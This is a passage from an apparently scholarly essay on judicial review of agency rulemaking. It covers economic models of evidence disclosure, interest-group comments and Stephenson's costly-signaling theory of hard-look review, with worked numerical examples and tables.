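Courts face this problem whenever an agency says it lacks data. Under *Fox*, judges cannot fault an agency for lacking data that nobody could obtain. This rule is fair to an agency that really has no data, but it also protects one that is hiding an unwelcome study. White wrote in *State Farm* that the record must support any uncertainty an agency relies on, which in effect requires the agency to provide evidence that it does not know. A list of every study an agency had commissioned would probably help a judge more than a longer explanation, because an agency can hide a study only while the judge is unsure whether it exists.

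Evidence also has to be easy to communicate and check. Grossman pointed out that a doctor could hardly explain his research on ulcers to a patient without first providing four years of medical school. He could call himself the best ulcer doctor in the world, but nobody could verify such a vague claim. EPA's bare assurance in 1971 about the cost of its cement standard was a similar claim. When disclosure is burdensome, people with poor evidence can stay silent even if everyone knows they have evidence. If showing a transcript were as burdensome to a student as losing 0.2 grade points, students below 2.4 would not bother. The legal scholar Matthew Stephenson has argued that the effort of producing a record can itself inform a judge, but in the disclosure argument that effort only hinders disclosure.

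The reviewer's attention is limited too. Milgrom considered a buyer who can absorb only so many facts. The salesman reports that many of his best facts, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. A judge who has time for only ten studies from a large docket should expect the agency to present the ten that best support its decision.

Finally, the reviewer needs to be able to respond in small steps. A buyer can pay a little more for each extra apple, but a court mostly either upholds a rule or sends it back. According to *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022), a sender can hold back some information if the receiver has only a few possible actions. An agency with overwhelming evidence gets the same result as one whose evidence is just sufficient, so it has no reason to show that its evidence is stronger. Both can say that "tests at several plants support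 the limit". Some agencies with inadequate evidence can say it too, as long as the typical agency that says it has good enough evidence for the judge to uphold the rule.

### Parties with opposing evidence

A judge who cannot tell what is missing may hear about it from the other side. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1985 working paper, published in a journal in 1986), Milgrom and Roberts examined whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker is shrewd and knows which facts matter and what each party wants. If the decision maker is naive or poorly informed, competition is generally not enough. But the decision maker needs less shrewdness and prior knowledge if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. According to the economists Gentzkow and Kamenica, the central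 result is that everything comes out if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known.

In the cement case, EPA wanted to show that plants could meet the limit, and the manufacturers wanted to show that the plants could not. Whichever was true, one side had a reason to make it known. But that side also needed the evidence, and the manufacturers did not have the details of the kiln tests until the lawsuit.

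Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, note that most earlier work assumed that all informed parties have the same information. In their model, each party draws its own evidence and may have none. If disclosing and hiding are both free, adding a second party does not change what the first discloses, because the first wants its own message to make the best possible impression. The second party still contributes its own evidence.

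When disclosure costs money, a party discloses less if a second party joins. Suppose that, on its own, the first party would gain just enough from disclosing its evidence to cover the cost. Once the second party joins, the first expects the other's evidence, on average, to move the decision maker closer to the truth. That would undo some of the damage from staying silent, so disclosing is no longer worth the cost. The decision maker can end up worse off with two parties than with one, even if the two want opposite things.

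If hiding evidence is expensive, as when the hider risks a fine, a second party has the opposite effect. A party undecided between disclosing and hiding its evidence has evidence worse than its silence suggests. It expects the other party's evidence to expose this, so it gains less from hiding. As an example of such a cost, Kartik and colleagues cite the $70 million that NHTSA fined Honda in January 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years.

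An agency does not face such fines for leaving out a study, but courts do penalize companies that hold back objections and agencies that ignore serious comments. Under the model, opposing comments should draw out more evidence where such penalties apply. If documentation is the main burden, an agency may leave some of its evidence off the record and rely on the commenters' evidence instead.

### An agency that does not mind which policy wins

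So far the expert already has the evidence and wants a particular outcome. Many agency staff may not care much which way a rule comes out, and the difficulty is getting them to investigate in the first place. Gailmard and Patty built their model around such an agency. One of two policies, 0 or 1, is right, and nobody knows which at the start. The game then goes in this order:

1. The agency decides how much effort to put into investigating. More effort gives it a better chance of learning which policy is right.
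2. It issues a rule that adopts one of the policies.
3. It puts its evidence on the record. If it found none, the record is thin, meaning that it contains little or no hard evidence for the choice.
4. An interest group that always wants policy 1 decides how hard to investigate.
5. The group submits what it found or stays silent.
6. The court upholds the rule or reverses it.

The agency dislikes work and being reversed by the court. If the agency learns the truth, it has no motive to hide what it found, so it adopts the right policy and shows its evidence. The court's decision is then certain, so the group does nothing. If the agency learns nothing, it still has to choose a rule, and the group has a reason to investigate. The group will report evidence for policy 1 and hide evidence for policy 0, and the judges know this.

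This simplified example uses illustrative numbers, not Gailmard and Patty's own, and holds the group's effort fixed. Policies 0 and 1 are equally likely to be right, and the group learns which is right with probability 0.6. If policy 1 is right, the group stays silent only when it has learned nothing, which has probability 0.4. If policy 0 is right, the group always stays silent, because it has either learned nothing or learned something it does not want to report. The probability that policy 0 is right and the group is silent is therefore 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the probability that policy 1 is right and the group is silent is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the group is silent, policy 0 is right with probability 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, and policy 1 with probability about 0.29.

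A judge who knows nothing about the subject can therefore read the same thin record differently depending on whom the rule favors. If the rule adopts policy 0, the group had strong reason to attack it but found no evidence to use, which counts in the rule's favor. If the rule adopts policy 1, the group had strong reason to defend it but offered no evidence, which counts against the rule.

The prospect of comments also affects how hard the agency works. Let *k* be the agency's loss from a reversal, *R* the chance that the court reverses if the agency has learned nothing, and *κ* (kappa) how steeply the burden of effort rises. Let *e* be both the agency's effort and its chance of learning the truth. The expected loss from reversal is then (1 − *e*)*kR*, and the burden of effort is *κe*²/2. The agency adds effort until the burden of a little more equals the resulting reduction in expected loss,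 which happens at *e* = *kR*/*κ*.

In an example with *k* = 8 and *κ* = 10, the court upholds a thin rule for policy 0 unless someone contradicts it. The agency then loses only if policy 1 was right and the group found out, so *R* is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and effort is 0.24. Without the group, *R* would be zero and the agency would not investigate. The agency does not care about the policy and the judge has no expertise, but the agency still investigates because someone with a grievance might find out what it had not looked for.

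The table compares this with other ways of treating thin records. Its last two columns give the chance that a correct rule takes effect, which is how Gailmard and Patty measure social welfare. A reversal counts as zero because it leaves no rule in place.

| How the court treats thin records | Policy an uninformed agency picks | *R* | Effort if *k* = 8 | Correct rule takes effect, *k* = 8 | Correct rule takes effect, *k* = 2 |
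|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upholds policy 0 unless contradicted, reverses policy 1 unless supported | 0 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Reverses either policy unless the group supplies support | 1 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Always upholds policy 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reverses either policy, and no group can help | Either | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The second row biases the agency toward the group. It looks like ordinary hard-look review, since the court goes only by the evidence. But an uninformed agency that picks policy 0 is sure to lose, because the group will never produce evidence for it. If the agency picks policy 1, the group may produce evidence that saves the rule, so the agency picks policy 1 whenever it lacks evidence. That possibility also lets the agency work less than it would without the group, 0.56 against 0.80.

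In the third row, the agency gives the group what it wants, the court approves and nobody investigates. According to Gailmard and Patty's *Supplemental Information for “Participation, Process, & Policy”* (2016), which contains the proofs, this can be the best arrangement if the group's favorite policy is very likely to be right anyway.

Deferring to a rule that has a thin record and goes against the group is best only if the agency minds reversal little compared with the effort of investigating, the group's interests differ enough from the public's, and the group finds it hard to learn more. In the example, deference does better than general skepticism if *k* is 2 and worse if *k* is 8. Reading a thin record by whom it favors is therefore a sound way to estimate whether the rule is right, but a court that also wants the agency to work harder may sometimes have to reverse a rule that is probably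 right.

The account so far holds the group's effort fixed, but in the full model the group investigates only if its findings could change the result. The group need not challenge thin rules for policy 0 if the court is sure to reverse them, or defend thin rules for policy 1 if the court is sure to uphold them. The court therefore faces a trade-off over policy 0, because the threat of reversal makes the agency work harder but the group work less.

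The threat of reversal also has to be believable. In the model, a wrong rule is no worse than no rule, so a court that cared only about the case before it would never reverse, even if the rule had only a 0.29 chance of being right. For the threat to work, judges must be willing to reverse for the sake of future cases, as a court that follows its own precedents might be. If wrong rules do real harm, a 0.29 chance of being right may be reason enough to reverse.

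The model has only one group, while *State Farm* had car makers on one side and insurers on the other. With a capable group on each side, silence from both would reveal little about which policy is right. Silence also reveals almost nothing if the group could not investigate, and not every affected interest sends comments. If the group in the example learned the truth with probability 0.1 instead of 0.6, its silence would raise the chance that policy 0 is right only from 0.5 to about 0.53, and the agency's effort would fall from 0.24 to 0.04. EPA put the cement manufacturers in roughly that position by withholding its test methods, so one benefit of a duty to disclose data is that it makes commenters' silence informative.

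### Can an agency fake its evidence?

The models of Grossman, Milgrom, Dye, and Gailmard and Patty all let the expert hide evidence but not falsify it. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* states that Grossman's and Milgrom's result holds only if antifraud laws are strong enough to keep sellers from lying. Kartik and colleagues justify ruling out false reports by supposing that a sender caught making one faces a large penalty.

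Agencies fit this assumption only partly. When an agency loses, the court usually sends the rule back and asks for better reasons, which is mild compared with a $70 million fine. Someone also has to catch the error. EPA's figure for the Dragon plant stood on the record as if it were hard evidence until Ralph Striker redid the calculation.

Some of what agencies file does not fit the assumption that evidence can be checked. An engineer can measure a kiln again, but nobody can check a forecast of seat belt use before the cars are on the road. A record can also mislead without containing anything false. If Nova Scotia was right about the FDA's spore experiments, the results could be accurate and still be poor evidence about the fish that people buy.

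Falsification would also change the simplified example. Suppose an uninformed agency could invent evidence for free and the court believed it unless somebody proved it wrong. If the agency invented evidence for policy 0, it would face a 0.3 risk of exposure, since the group would look for the truth and report it if it helped the group. It would face no such risk with policy 1, because the only party able to expose the invented evidence would benefit from it. The agency would adopt policy 1 with an impressive record and do no research. Preventing this requires a second group that wants policy 0 and has the means to check the evidence.

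In practice, lying is usually costly even when it is possible. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find that under some conditions, when falsifying is costly, each party distorts less if the others reveal more, but when disclosing is costly, each party reveals less if the others reveal more. Opposing experts may therefore be most useful where an agency could shade its numbers, and less useful where the main obstacle to disclosure is the expense of writing everything up.

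When an agency's work becomes easier to check, the agency may change what it publishes. *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (2025) models a sender who designs a public test and readers who, after seeing the result, can make the effort to find out the truth for themselves. If all the readers need the same degree of confidence before they accept, easier checking can lead the sender to run a more informative test. If some readers are easier to convince than others, the sender may run a less informative one, and the readers' extra checking may not make up for what they lose.

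## Can a judge who does not understand the reasons still learn from them?

Putting evidence on the record helps a judge only if the judge can evaluate it. Most federal judges have little training in science or economics, and the records they review may depend on toxicology or computer models of air pollution. In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), a challenge to EPA's emission limits for coal-fired power plants, the D.C. Circuit upheld the limits in a 110-page opinion but admitted, "We are not engineers, computer modelers, economists or statisticians."

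Some critics think judges' lack of understanding undermines hard-look review altogether. *A Costly Signaling Theory of Hard Look Review* (Stephenson 2006) sets out their case before answering it. The political scientist Martin Shapiro wrote in 1983 that courts "cannot take a hard look at materials they cannot understand". In a 1988 book he added that agencies hire more lawyers to get past the courts, and dress up their guesses in "costumes of technocratic rationality". The law professor Thomas McGarity thought judges often cannot tell which points matter in a complicated rule. If these critics are right, judges cannot tell good reasons from bad ones, and a well-staffed agency can supply impressive reasons for almost anything.

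Scholars can also disagree about whether a particular court understood the record. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out EPA's ban on asbestos products. It called EPA's treatment of the economic costs "cavalier" and wanted a fuller discussion of substitute products and exposure estimates. Cass Sunstein faulted part of the court's analysis but liked the result because it stopped EPA from relying on unjustified assumptions. McGarity thought the judges lacked the expertise for such confident criticism and "almost certainly got it wrong".

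The critics also object that rulemaking has become slow and expensive. In 1992 another appeals court rejected limits that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had set for 428 workplace air contaminants, because OSHA had not explained the risk from each one. The judges accepted that OSHA lacked the resources for 428 detailed analyses but held that the statute required them. Shapiro (1996), in *A Golden Anniversary?*, complained that the Administrative Procedure Act had made rulemaking "painfully cumbersome, costly, and slow". Lawyers call this slowdown *ossification*. McGarity (1992), in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, warned that agencies were turning to ways of making policy that involved the public less.

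Stephenson noticed that these complaints do not fit together well. If judges learn nothing from long explanations, it is odd that agencies devote so many resources to them. He answers that judges may learn from how much agencies devote to the explanations.

### How an expensive record can inform a judge

Economists had already used this idea to explain advertising that contains no facts. A company can recoup the cost of a lavish campaign only if customers buy again, so the spending is a sign that the company expects them to like the product.

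Stephenson's version for agencies needs two assumptions. First, the more a rule is worth to the agency, the more it must be worth to the court on average, even if the court is harder to satisfy. Second, judges must be able to estimate roughly how much the agency spent on a record from its thoroughness, detail and polish, even if they don't understand the argument. Stephenson believes judges learn something from content, but for most of the article he assumes they don't so that he can study the effect of spending separately.

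He illustrates this with an imaginary OSHA rule that will save between zero and 20 lives a year, with every number equally likely. Only OSHA knows the number. It thinks the rule worthwhile above 12, but the court would want at least 18. If OSHA issues the rule, the court can infer that it will save between 12 and 20 lives, or 16 on average, which is not enough. But suppose OSHA also produces a record, and the effort this takes raises its own threshold by four lives, to 16. The court can then infer that the rule will save between 16 and 20 lives, or 18 on average, so it upholds the rule.

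The appendix turns this into a game. With probability *p* the agency is informed, meaning that it knows *b*, the rule's benefit to it. Otherwise it knows only the average benefit. An agency that issues a rule spends an amount *x* on the record. The court cannot see *b* or *x*, but it can see the quality of the record,

*s* = *x* / (1 + *t*(1 − *θ*)),

where *θ* (theta) is 1 if the agency is informed and 0 if it is not, and *t* is the extra cost of producing a good record without knowing the subject. The court then decides. If it upholds the rule, the agency gains *b* − *x* and the court gains *b* − *j*. If it strikes the rule down, the agency loses *x* and the court gains nothing. The agency likes any rule with a positive *b*, so *j* measures how much stricter the court is. (Stephenson also lets uninformed agencies write worse rules, which matters less for the basic argument.)

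Suppose the agency is always informed, so *s* equals *x*. Let *b* be equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and let *j* be 0.7. If records are free, the agency issues every rule it can. The average benefit of these rules is 0.5, which is below *j*, so the court strikes them down. If the court requires a record that costs 0.4, the agency issues a rule only when *b* is above 0.4. The average benefit is then (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7, which just meets *j*, so the court upholds the rules.

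Half of the rules that the court upholds have benefits between 0.4 and 0.7, and it would strike those down if it knew their benefits. In Stephenson's model the agency spends only as much as it needs to, so in this example the court's gains from the good rules just offset its losses from the bad ones. Averaged over all the rules it might issue, the agency gains 0.18 after spending 0.24 on records.

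If the judges could check *b* themselves without effort, they would uphold only rules with *b* above 0.7. The court would then gain 0.045 on average and the agency 0.255, since the agency would no longer have to spend resources on an impressive record. Both would be better off with evidence that judges can check.

The court could also get only the rules it wants by insisting on a record that costs 0.7. But if an agency produced a record that cost 0.5, the court would infer an average benefit of 0.75 and want to uphold the rule. To keep to the higher standard for the sake of future cases, it would have to strike down rules it expects to be good. Judges face the same difficulty when they threaten to reverse thin records.

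Whether the spending is a waste depends on what else the agency would have done with the money. Stephenson says society loses little if officials would have spent it on perks, but could lose a lot if the money came from other useful rules or from extra taxes. In the example, each rule that takes effect uses up 0.4 to deliver an average benefit of 0.7.

He also suggests that ossification may let judges screen out rules that the agency does not value much. But an agency bears the full burden of writing the record without receiving all of a rule's benefits, so it may abandon a rule that would have been well worth the effort for the public. The screening also fails if, as McGarity warned, the agency can make the same policy through a less burdensome procedure.

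### Showing that the agency knows something

Agencies sometimes regulate without having learned much. Such an agency can still hire good writers, but it may need more time and effort to produce a record without obvious gaps. Stephenson calls this extra burden the *ignorance tax* and measures it with *t*. At *t* = 1, an uninformed agency must put in twice as much effort as an informed one to produce a record of the same quality. If *t* were infinite, it could not produce the record at all, which resembles the assumption in the disclosure models that nobody can fake evidence.

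Suppose the agency is informed half the time, and *b* is again spread evenly between 0 and 1. An uninformed agency expects a rule to be worth 0.5, so it will not spend more than that on the record. The table shows how much an informed agency must spend before the court will uphold its rule.

| Court's standard (*j*) | *t* = 0 | *t* = 1 | *t* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
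| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The column for *t* = 1 contains all three equilibria, or stable outcomes, in Stephenson's model. If *j* is 0.52, informed and uninformed agencies both issue rules with a modest record. The court upholds them without knowing which kind of agency wrote them, because the average rule from the two kinds is good enough.

At *j* = 0.6, the average benefit of the rules would be too low for the court to uphold them if uninformed agencies took part. Informed agencies therefore raise the quality of the record to 0.25. An uninformed agency would have to spend 0.5 to match this, which is all it expects to gain from the rule, so it gives up. The remaining rules have an average benefit of 0.625, so the court upholds them.

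At *j* = 0.7, an average of 0.625 is still too low, so the informed agency has to spend 0.4 to show that the rule is also valuable. That is more than it takes to deter an uninformed agency.

As the ignorance tax, *t*, falls to zero, informed agencies lose their advantage in writing records. They can still prove that they know something, but only by spending 0.5, which is what a guessing agency would expect to gain. With *j* at 0.6, that is two and a half times what they spend when *t* is 4. The tax is also the only part of the model that lets judges detect a poor argument. Without it, they can learn only how much the agency spent. If writing also becomes easy, they cannot learn much from that either, a concern raised about AI drafting on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*.

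A high *t* does not prove that a rule is good. At *t* = 9, an informed agency could deter uninformed ones with a record that cost it only 0.05. It would then issue any rule worth more than 0.05, and those rules would have an average benefit of 0.525. A court that wanted an average benefit of 0.6 would strike the rule down even though it knew the agency had done its research.

Surprisingly, when *j* is 0.52, an agency that is informed nine times out of ten needs to spend only about half as much on its record as one that is informed half the time, because the court already trusts it more. Stephenson points out that if records worked by conveying knowledge, more expert agencies should write better ones. Researchers could in principle test which prediction is right.

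### When records become cheaper

If the agency that is always informed could produce the same record for 0.04 instead of 0.4, it would issue any rule worth more than 0.04. The average benefit would fall to 0.52, below the 0.7 the court wants, so the court should no longer accept the record even though it looks the same. Judges who had not noticed the change would uphold 96% of the rules the agency might consider, instead of 60%. Such a large drop in the effort needed to produce a record is no longer far-fetched. Notice & Comment described a 2025 proposal from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, to save "93% of Man Hours" in rulemaking with AI.

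Judges who do notice can ask the agency to write more. If expense rises in proportion to length, the agency must write ten times as much as before to send the same signal. But the court then has to read it. In a 1990 case about cleaning up hazardous waste, Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, asked whether the government had considered how long it takes to work through a record of forty or fifty thousand pages. Stephenson's model includes the agency's burden in writing the record but not the court's burden in reading it.

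Rich agencies raise the same problem. An agency with many skilled lawyers may spend only 0.2 on a record that costs a typical agency 0.4. Its rules would then have an average benefit of 0.6, and a judge who assumed the usual expense would wrongly uphold them. Stephenson replies that judges will eventually learn which agencies find records easy to write and expect more from those agencies, so none gains a lasting advantage.

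This requires judges to know how burdensome the effort was for the particular agency, and Stephenson admits that it is hard to explain why they would be good at this. It also gives agencies a reason to claim they are short of staff, since a court that believes them will accept a weaker record. Some judges seem to expect less of agencies with few resources, while others reject the idea.

Stephenson applies the same reasoning to search warrants. Magistrates approve almost every application, often after only a brief look, yet searches with warrants usually find evidence. One explanation is that applying takes effort, so the police apply only when they have good reason to expect to find something. The magistrate can rely on this without learning much from the application itself.

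Stephenson predicts that if a state lets officers apply by telephone, magistrates will become less willing to grant a given application, all else being equal. The approval rate may not fall, because officers may expect this and drop their weakest requests. Magistrates might also question officers more closely, which would restore some of the burden of applying and may be a better way to set it at the right level. The prediction would be hard to test, because states that choose telephone warrants may differ from the others in ways that also affect how magistrates decide.

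### Whether the court wants what the agency wants

In the examples so far, the court and the agency have disagreed only about how much benefit is enough, but an agency may also care about things that the court considers irrelevant. In another of Stephenson's examples, OSHA values both the lives a rule saves and its political benefits, while the court cares only about the lives. Political benefits are measured in the number of lives OSHA would consider equally valuable, and each benefit is equally likely to be anything from zero to 20. OSHA issues the rule if the two add up to more than 10, and the court wants an average of 15 lives saved.

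Stephenson calculates that OSHA would have to spend the equivalent of ten lives on the record to bring the average number of lives saved up to 15. That is too low if the two benefits are independent, because he treats every total from 10 to 40 as equally likely, when totals near the middle are more likely than extreme ones. Spending the equivalent of ten lives shows that the total is at least 20, which implies an average of only 13.3 lives saved. OSHA would have to spend the equivalent of 15 lives to bring the average up to 15. If OSHA cared only about saving lives and still needed to save more than 10 to regulate, its decision to regulate would already imply an average of 15, and it would not need an expensive record.

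The signal still works in this example, but the agency has to spend much more to send it. Stephenson concedes that the signal would fail completely if the agency cared only about things the court considers irrelevant.

The signal could even work against the agency. In *Modeling Agency/Court Interaction* (2007), Tiller and Cross responded to a companion article in which Stephenson argued that formal procedures can show judges how important a policy is to an agency. They replied that liberal judges do not want to help a conservative agency achieve its most important goals, so they may become more suspicious of a rule if the agency goes to great trouble over it. Judges who share the agency's politics would approve the rule anyway, so the agency has no reason to impress them.

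In earlier work, Tiller and Cross found that appeals courts deferred to agencies' legal interpretations between 33% and 81% of the time, depending on the politics of the judges and of the decision. Their point about friendly judges fits Stephenson's model, in which a court that is no stricter than the agency requires no signal. Their point about hostile judges is a bigger problem for the model, because it reverses the assumption that a rule worth more to the agency is also worth more to the court. Putting more effort into the record is therefore most likely to help when the agency and the court share a goal, such as preventing deaths at work, but disagree about how much to spend on it. If the parties are fighting over the rule, a judge may learn only that the agency badly wants to win. The agency also writes the record before it knows which judges will hear the case, so it cannot tell whether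 more effort will help.

### Do judges really respond to effort?

Judges say they assess an agency's reasons, and agency officials do not say they write long records to show commitment. Stephenson replies that neither group would want to admit that the records serve this purpose, and that they need not think of it in these terms, just as a street vendor who cannot read may understand marginal cost.

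Some opinions mention the size of the record. In 1983 the Supreme Court upheld a rule on nuclear power and called the "sheer volume of proceedings" impressive. Ten years later, a federal appeals court noted that an OSHA safety rule and its supporting reasons took up 178 densely packed pages, and upheld most of the rule. According to Notice & Comment, Alec Webley has argued that courts fault a preamble, the explanation published with a rule, for being too short but never for being too long, although the statute asks for a "concise" statement.

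These examples fit Stephenson's theory, but they also have other explanations. A short preamble may leave a serious comment unanswered, and judges can notice that without thinking about effort. A detailed record gives the agency's opponents more claims to check, so a judge may reasonably trust it more if those opponents find few mistakes. In *State Farm*, more effort would not have saved NHTSA's decision unless the agency had also discussed airbags.

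Effort also failed to save a 2023 SEC rule on companies that buy back their own shares. In *Regulatory History and Judicial Review*, Phillips and Moffa (2026) count 179 pages of explanation for 30 pages of changes to rules and forms. The Fifth Circuit still held that the SEC had not properly answered comments or analyzed costs and benefits. Phillips and Moffa think the SEC could easily have rebutted this with internal memos and emails, and want courts to accept such documents as evidence of an agency's reasoning at the time. If courts did, agencies could write shorter preambles, but judges would lose some of the signal that Stephenson describes.

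Longer explanations do not generally seem to help agencies in court. *Strength in Numbers (of Words)* (Moffa 2021) found no significant link between the length of a rule's preamble and its success in court. This is evidence against the idea that judges reward length, but weaker evidence against Stephenson's model, in which agencies write more when they expect a stricter court. Rules with long preambles would then face stricter courts, which could hide any benefit from the extra length.

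The frequency of reversals is harder to explain. In the model, an agency that knows exactly what the court wants never loses, because it either writes a good enough record or drops the rule. Stephenson allows that some reversals happen because agencies misjudge courts and courts misjudge agencies' effort. But Phillips and Moffa cite an average reversal rate of 46% across earlier studies. If agencies lose nearly half of the cases that reach a decision, agencies and courts probably understand each other less well than the model requires.

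Moffa (2020), in *Word Limited*, found that longer EPA rules had larger net benefits according to EPA's own estimates. EPA may put more effort into more valuable rules, or rules with large effects may need more text. Moffa also discusses an earlier study of 150 EPA rules, which found no significant link between the length of a rule and the time EPA took to finish it. EPA may have assigned more staff to the longer rules, or the longer rules may not have been more work, in which case a judge who took length as a sign of effort would have been mistaken.

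## Does court review make agencies learn more, or only write more?

A long record can signal commitment even if the agency learns nothing while writing it. Two defenders of hard-look review, the law professors Cass Sunstein and Mark Seidenfeld, have argued that strict judges make agencies do more research, because an agency has to understand its subject for its decisions to survive in court. Critics, including Shapiro and Pierce, think strict judges make agencies move money from research to lawyers.

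Stephenson (2007), in *Bureaucratic Decision Costs and Endogenous Agency Expertise*, found that the burden of producing a record would affect how much an agency learned even if both sides were wrong and research made it neither easier nor harder to satisfy a court.

### Agencies that would regulate anyway

In Stephenson's model, a court decides how burdensome it will be to issue a rule. The agency then chooses how much research to do, which may reveal the rule's true benefit, and decides whether to issue the rule. The court cannot observe the research or its results.

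Information is worth something to the agency only if it might change the decision. Suppose the benefit *b* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and issuing the rule imposes a burden *h*. (This example is not Stephenson's.) An agency that learns nothing expects a benefit of 0.5, so it issues the rule if *h* is below 0.5. Research helps this agency only if it shows that *b* is less than *h*, in which case the agency drops the rule and saves the difference. Research is therefore worth *h*²/2 on average. If *h* is above 0.5, an agency that learns nothing does not issue the rule. Research then helps only if it shows that *b* is greater than *h*, and is worth (1 − *h*)²/2 on average.

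The table assumes that learning the truth with probability *p* costs the agency *p*²/8, so the agency chooses *p* to be four times the value of the information.

| Burden (*h*) | What an uninformed agency does | Value of learning the truth | Chance of learning the truth | Share of possible rules issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Regulates | 0.02 | 0.08 | 98% |
| 0.4 | Regulates | 0.08 | 0.32 | 87% |
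| 0.5 | Either | 0.125 | 0.50 | 25% to 75% |
| 0.6 | Nothing | 0.08 | 0.32 | 13% |
| 0.8 | Nothing | 0.02 | 0.08 | 2% |

Making rules more burdensome therefore increases research until the agency is no longer sure that it wants the rule, and reduces research after that.

If a court sets the burden at its own standard, an informed agency will issue exactly the rules the court wants, but the burden also affects how likely the agency is to become informed. Suppose the court wants only rules with a benefit above 0.3. At a burden of 0.3, the agency has an 18% chance of learning the truth. The court does best at a burden of 0.45, where the chance is about 40%, as long as it does not mind the agency's spending on research. A court that wants benefits above 0.7 should set a lower burden of about 0.55, because at 0.7 the agency would rarely find the rules worth issuing. Stephenson shows more generally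 that the best burden lies between the court's standard and the benefit that an uninformed agency expects. Even a court that agrees with the agency about which rules are worthwhile may want to impose a burden, since the agency bears most of the expense of research and does less of it than the court would like.

The same reasoning applies when the agency has several options. If a court makes it harder to ban asbestos than to require warning labels, EPA will do more research if it would otherwise have banned asbestos without knowing much, and less if it would have required labels.

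The result depends on informed and uninformed agencies facing the same burden. Stephenson expects agencies would learn more if knowledge made a record easier to write, as his earlier idea of an ignorance tax implies. He also assumes that the court can fix the burden in advance and will not strike down the rule afterward. To apply his advice, a judge would need to know what the agency would have done without any research, and the agency has a strong incentive to leave that out of the record.

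Dragu and Board (2015), in *On Judicial Review in a Separation of Powers System*, also found that review by courts without expertise can lead to better-informed policy, and that such courts have an incentive to use their power in a way that respects expertise. Because these courts contribute no policy knowledge, any improvement has to come from how officials behave when they expect review.

### Research that judges cannot see

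An agency can improve a rule through work that a judge can see, such as holding hearings and writing thorough replies to comments, or through work that a judge mostly cannot see, such as careful analysis and informal talks with engineers. *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight* (Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson 2007) models a court that sees only some of this work and can only accept or reject the rule. In the model, the agency and the court both want a better rule, but they may disagree about how good it has to be.

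Suppose a rule's quality is 2√*v* + 2√*u*, where *v* is visible work and *u* is unseen work, and the agency's payoff is quality minus total work. Without review, the agency does one unit of each, and quality is 4. Now suppose the court insists on a quality of 6. It knows that the agency will still do only one unit of unseen work, because doing more would not affect the court's decision and would not otherwise be worth the effort. The court therefore requires four units of visible work. The agency does five units in total, although 2.25 units of each kind, or 4.5 in total, would have produced the same quality.

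In this example, review improves the rule, but all the extra effort goes into work that judges can see. The agency's payoff is 1, instead of the 1.5 it would get if judges could see everything. If the agency values the status quo at 1.2, it will abandon a rule that both it and the court would have preferred to the status quo.

The example assumes that neither kind of work affects the usefulness of the other. If the agency can learn from a published study of compliance costs much of what it would have learned by talking to industry, requiring the study will make it talk to industry less. If the two kinds of work make each other more useful, requiring the study will also lead the agency to do more unseen research.

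Because agencies benefit when judges can see their work, Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson recommend making disclosure easier and judges more expert, and they expect little from forcing agencies to disclose. Their reasoning applies when the work judges can't see makes a rule better. It applies less well to the cement tests that EPA withheld, because the details of those tests gave manufacturers grounds to attack the rule.

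In this model, whether review is good for the public depends on what is wrong with the agency. If the agency is lazy but wants the right things, the public can benefit from a court that is more hostile to regulation than the public is, provided the court does not deter the agency from regulating altogether. If the agency works hard but wants the wrong things, review helps only when it stops the agency from regulating. In that case, either banning the regulation or abolishing the review would do at least as well.

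### When judges also review the policy

A court that reviews only how carefully an agency worked, and not what it decided, can strengthen or weaken the agency's incentive to work. *Working smart and hard?* (Turner 2017) models such a court. The agency first decides how much to invest in being able to carry out its policy precisely, then learns the facts and chooses a policy. The court reviews the investment and upholds or overturns the agency's action. In this model, review changes the agency's effort only if that effort determines whether the court defers.

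Turner (2022), in *Reviewing Procedure versus Judging Substance*, compared this arrangement with one in which the court also sees and judges the policy. In an example with made-up numbers, the facts call for no rule (strictness 0) with probability 0.5, a moderate rule (strictness 1) with probability 0.4 and a strict rule (strictness 3) with probability 0.1. The agency wants the policy the facts call for, while the court always wants a policy one point less strict. The court's loss is the squared distance between the result and what it wants, plus 0.5 if the agency prepared carelessly to carry out the policy. Taking care adds 1 to the agency's loss, and a reversal leaves no rule in place.

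If the court considers only whether the agency took care, it upholds careful agencies and reverses careless ones. The agency therefore takes care, and it chooses the policy that fits the facts because its choice cannot affect the court's decision. The court's loss is then always 1.

If the court also judges the policy, it can infer from a moderate rule that the facts call for one. The court would rather have no rule in that case, so it reverses. Anticipating this, the agency does nothing when the facts call for a moderate rule. It can still issue a strict rule when the facts call for one, because the court prefers that to no rule. But since the court now upholds or reverses according to the policy, taking care no longer protects the agency from reversal, and it stops doing so. The court's average loss is 0.6 from the policies and 0.5 from carelessness, or 1.1 in total, which is higher than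 if it had ignored the policy.

The comparison reverses if taking care lowers the agency's payoff by only 0.3. The agency then takes care under either kind of review, and judging the policy reduces the court's loss from 1 to 0.6. The agency still ignores what it knows about the need for a moderate rule, but in that situation the court is happy with the result. Turner also describes agencies that exaggerate. If a strict rule is only slightly stricter than a moderate one, an agency may issue the strict rule when the facts call for the moderate one, because the court will accept it as a response to a serious problem.

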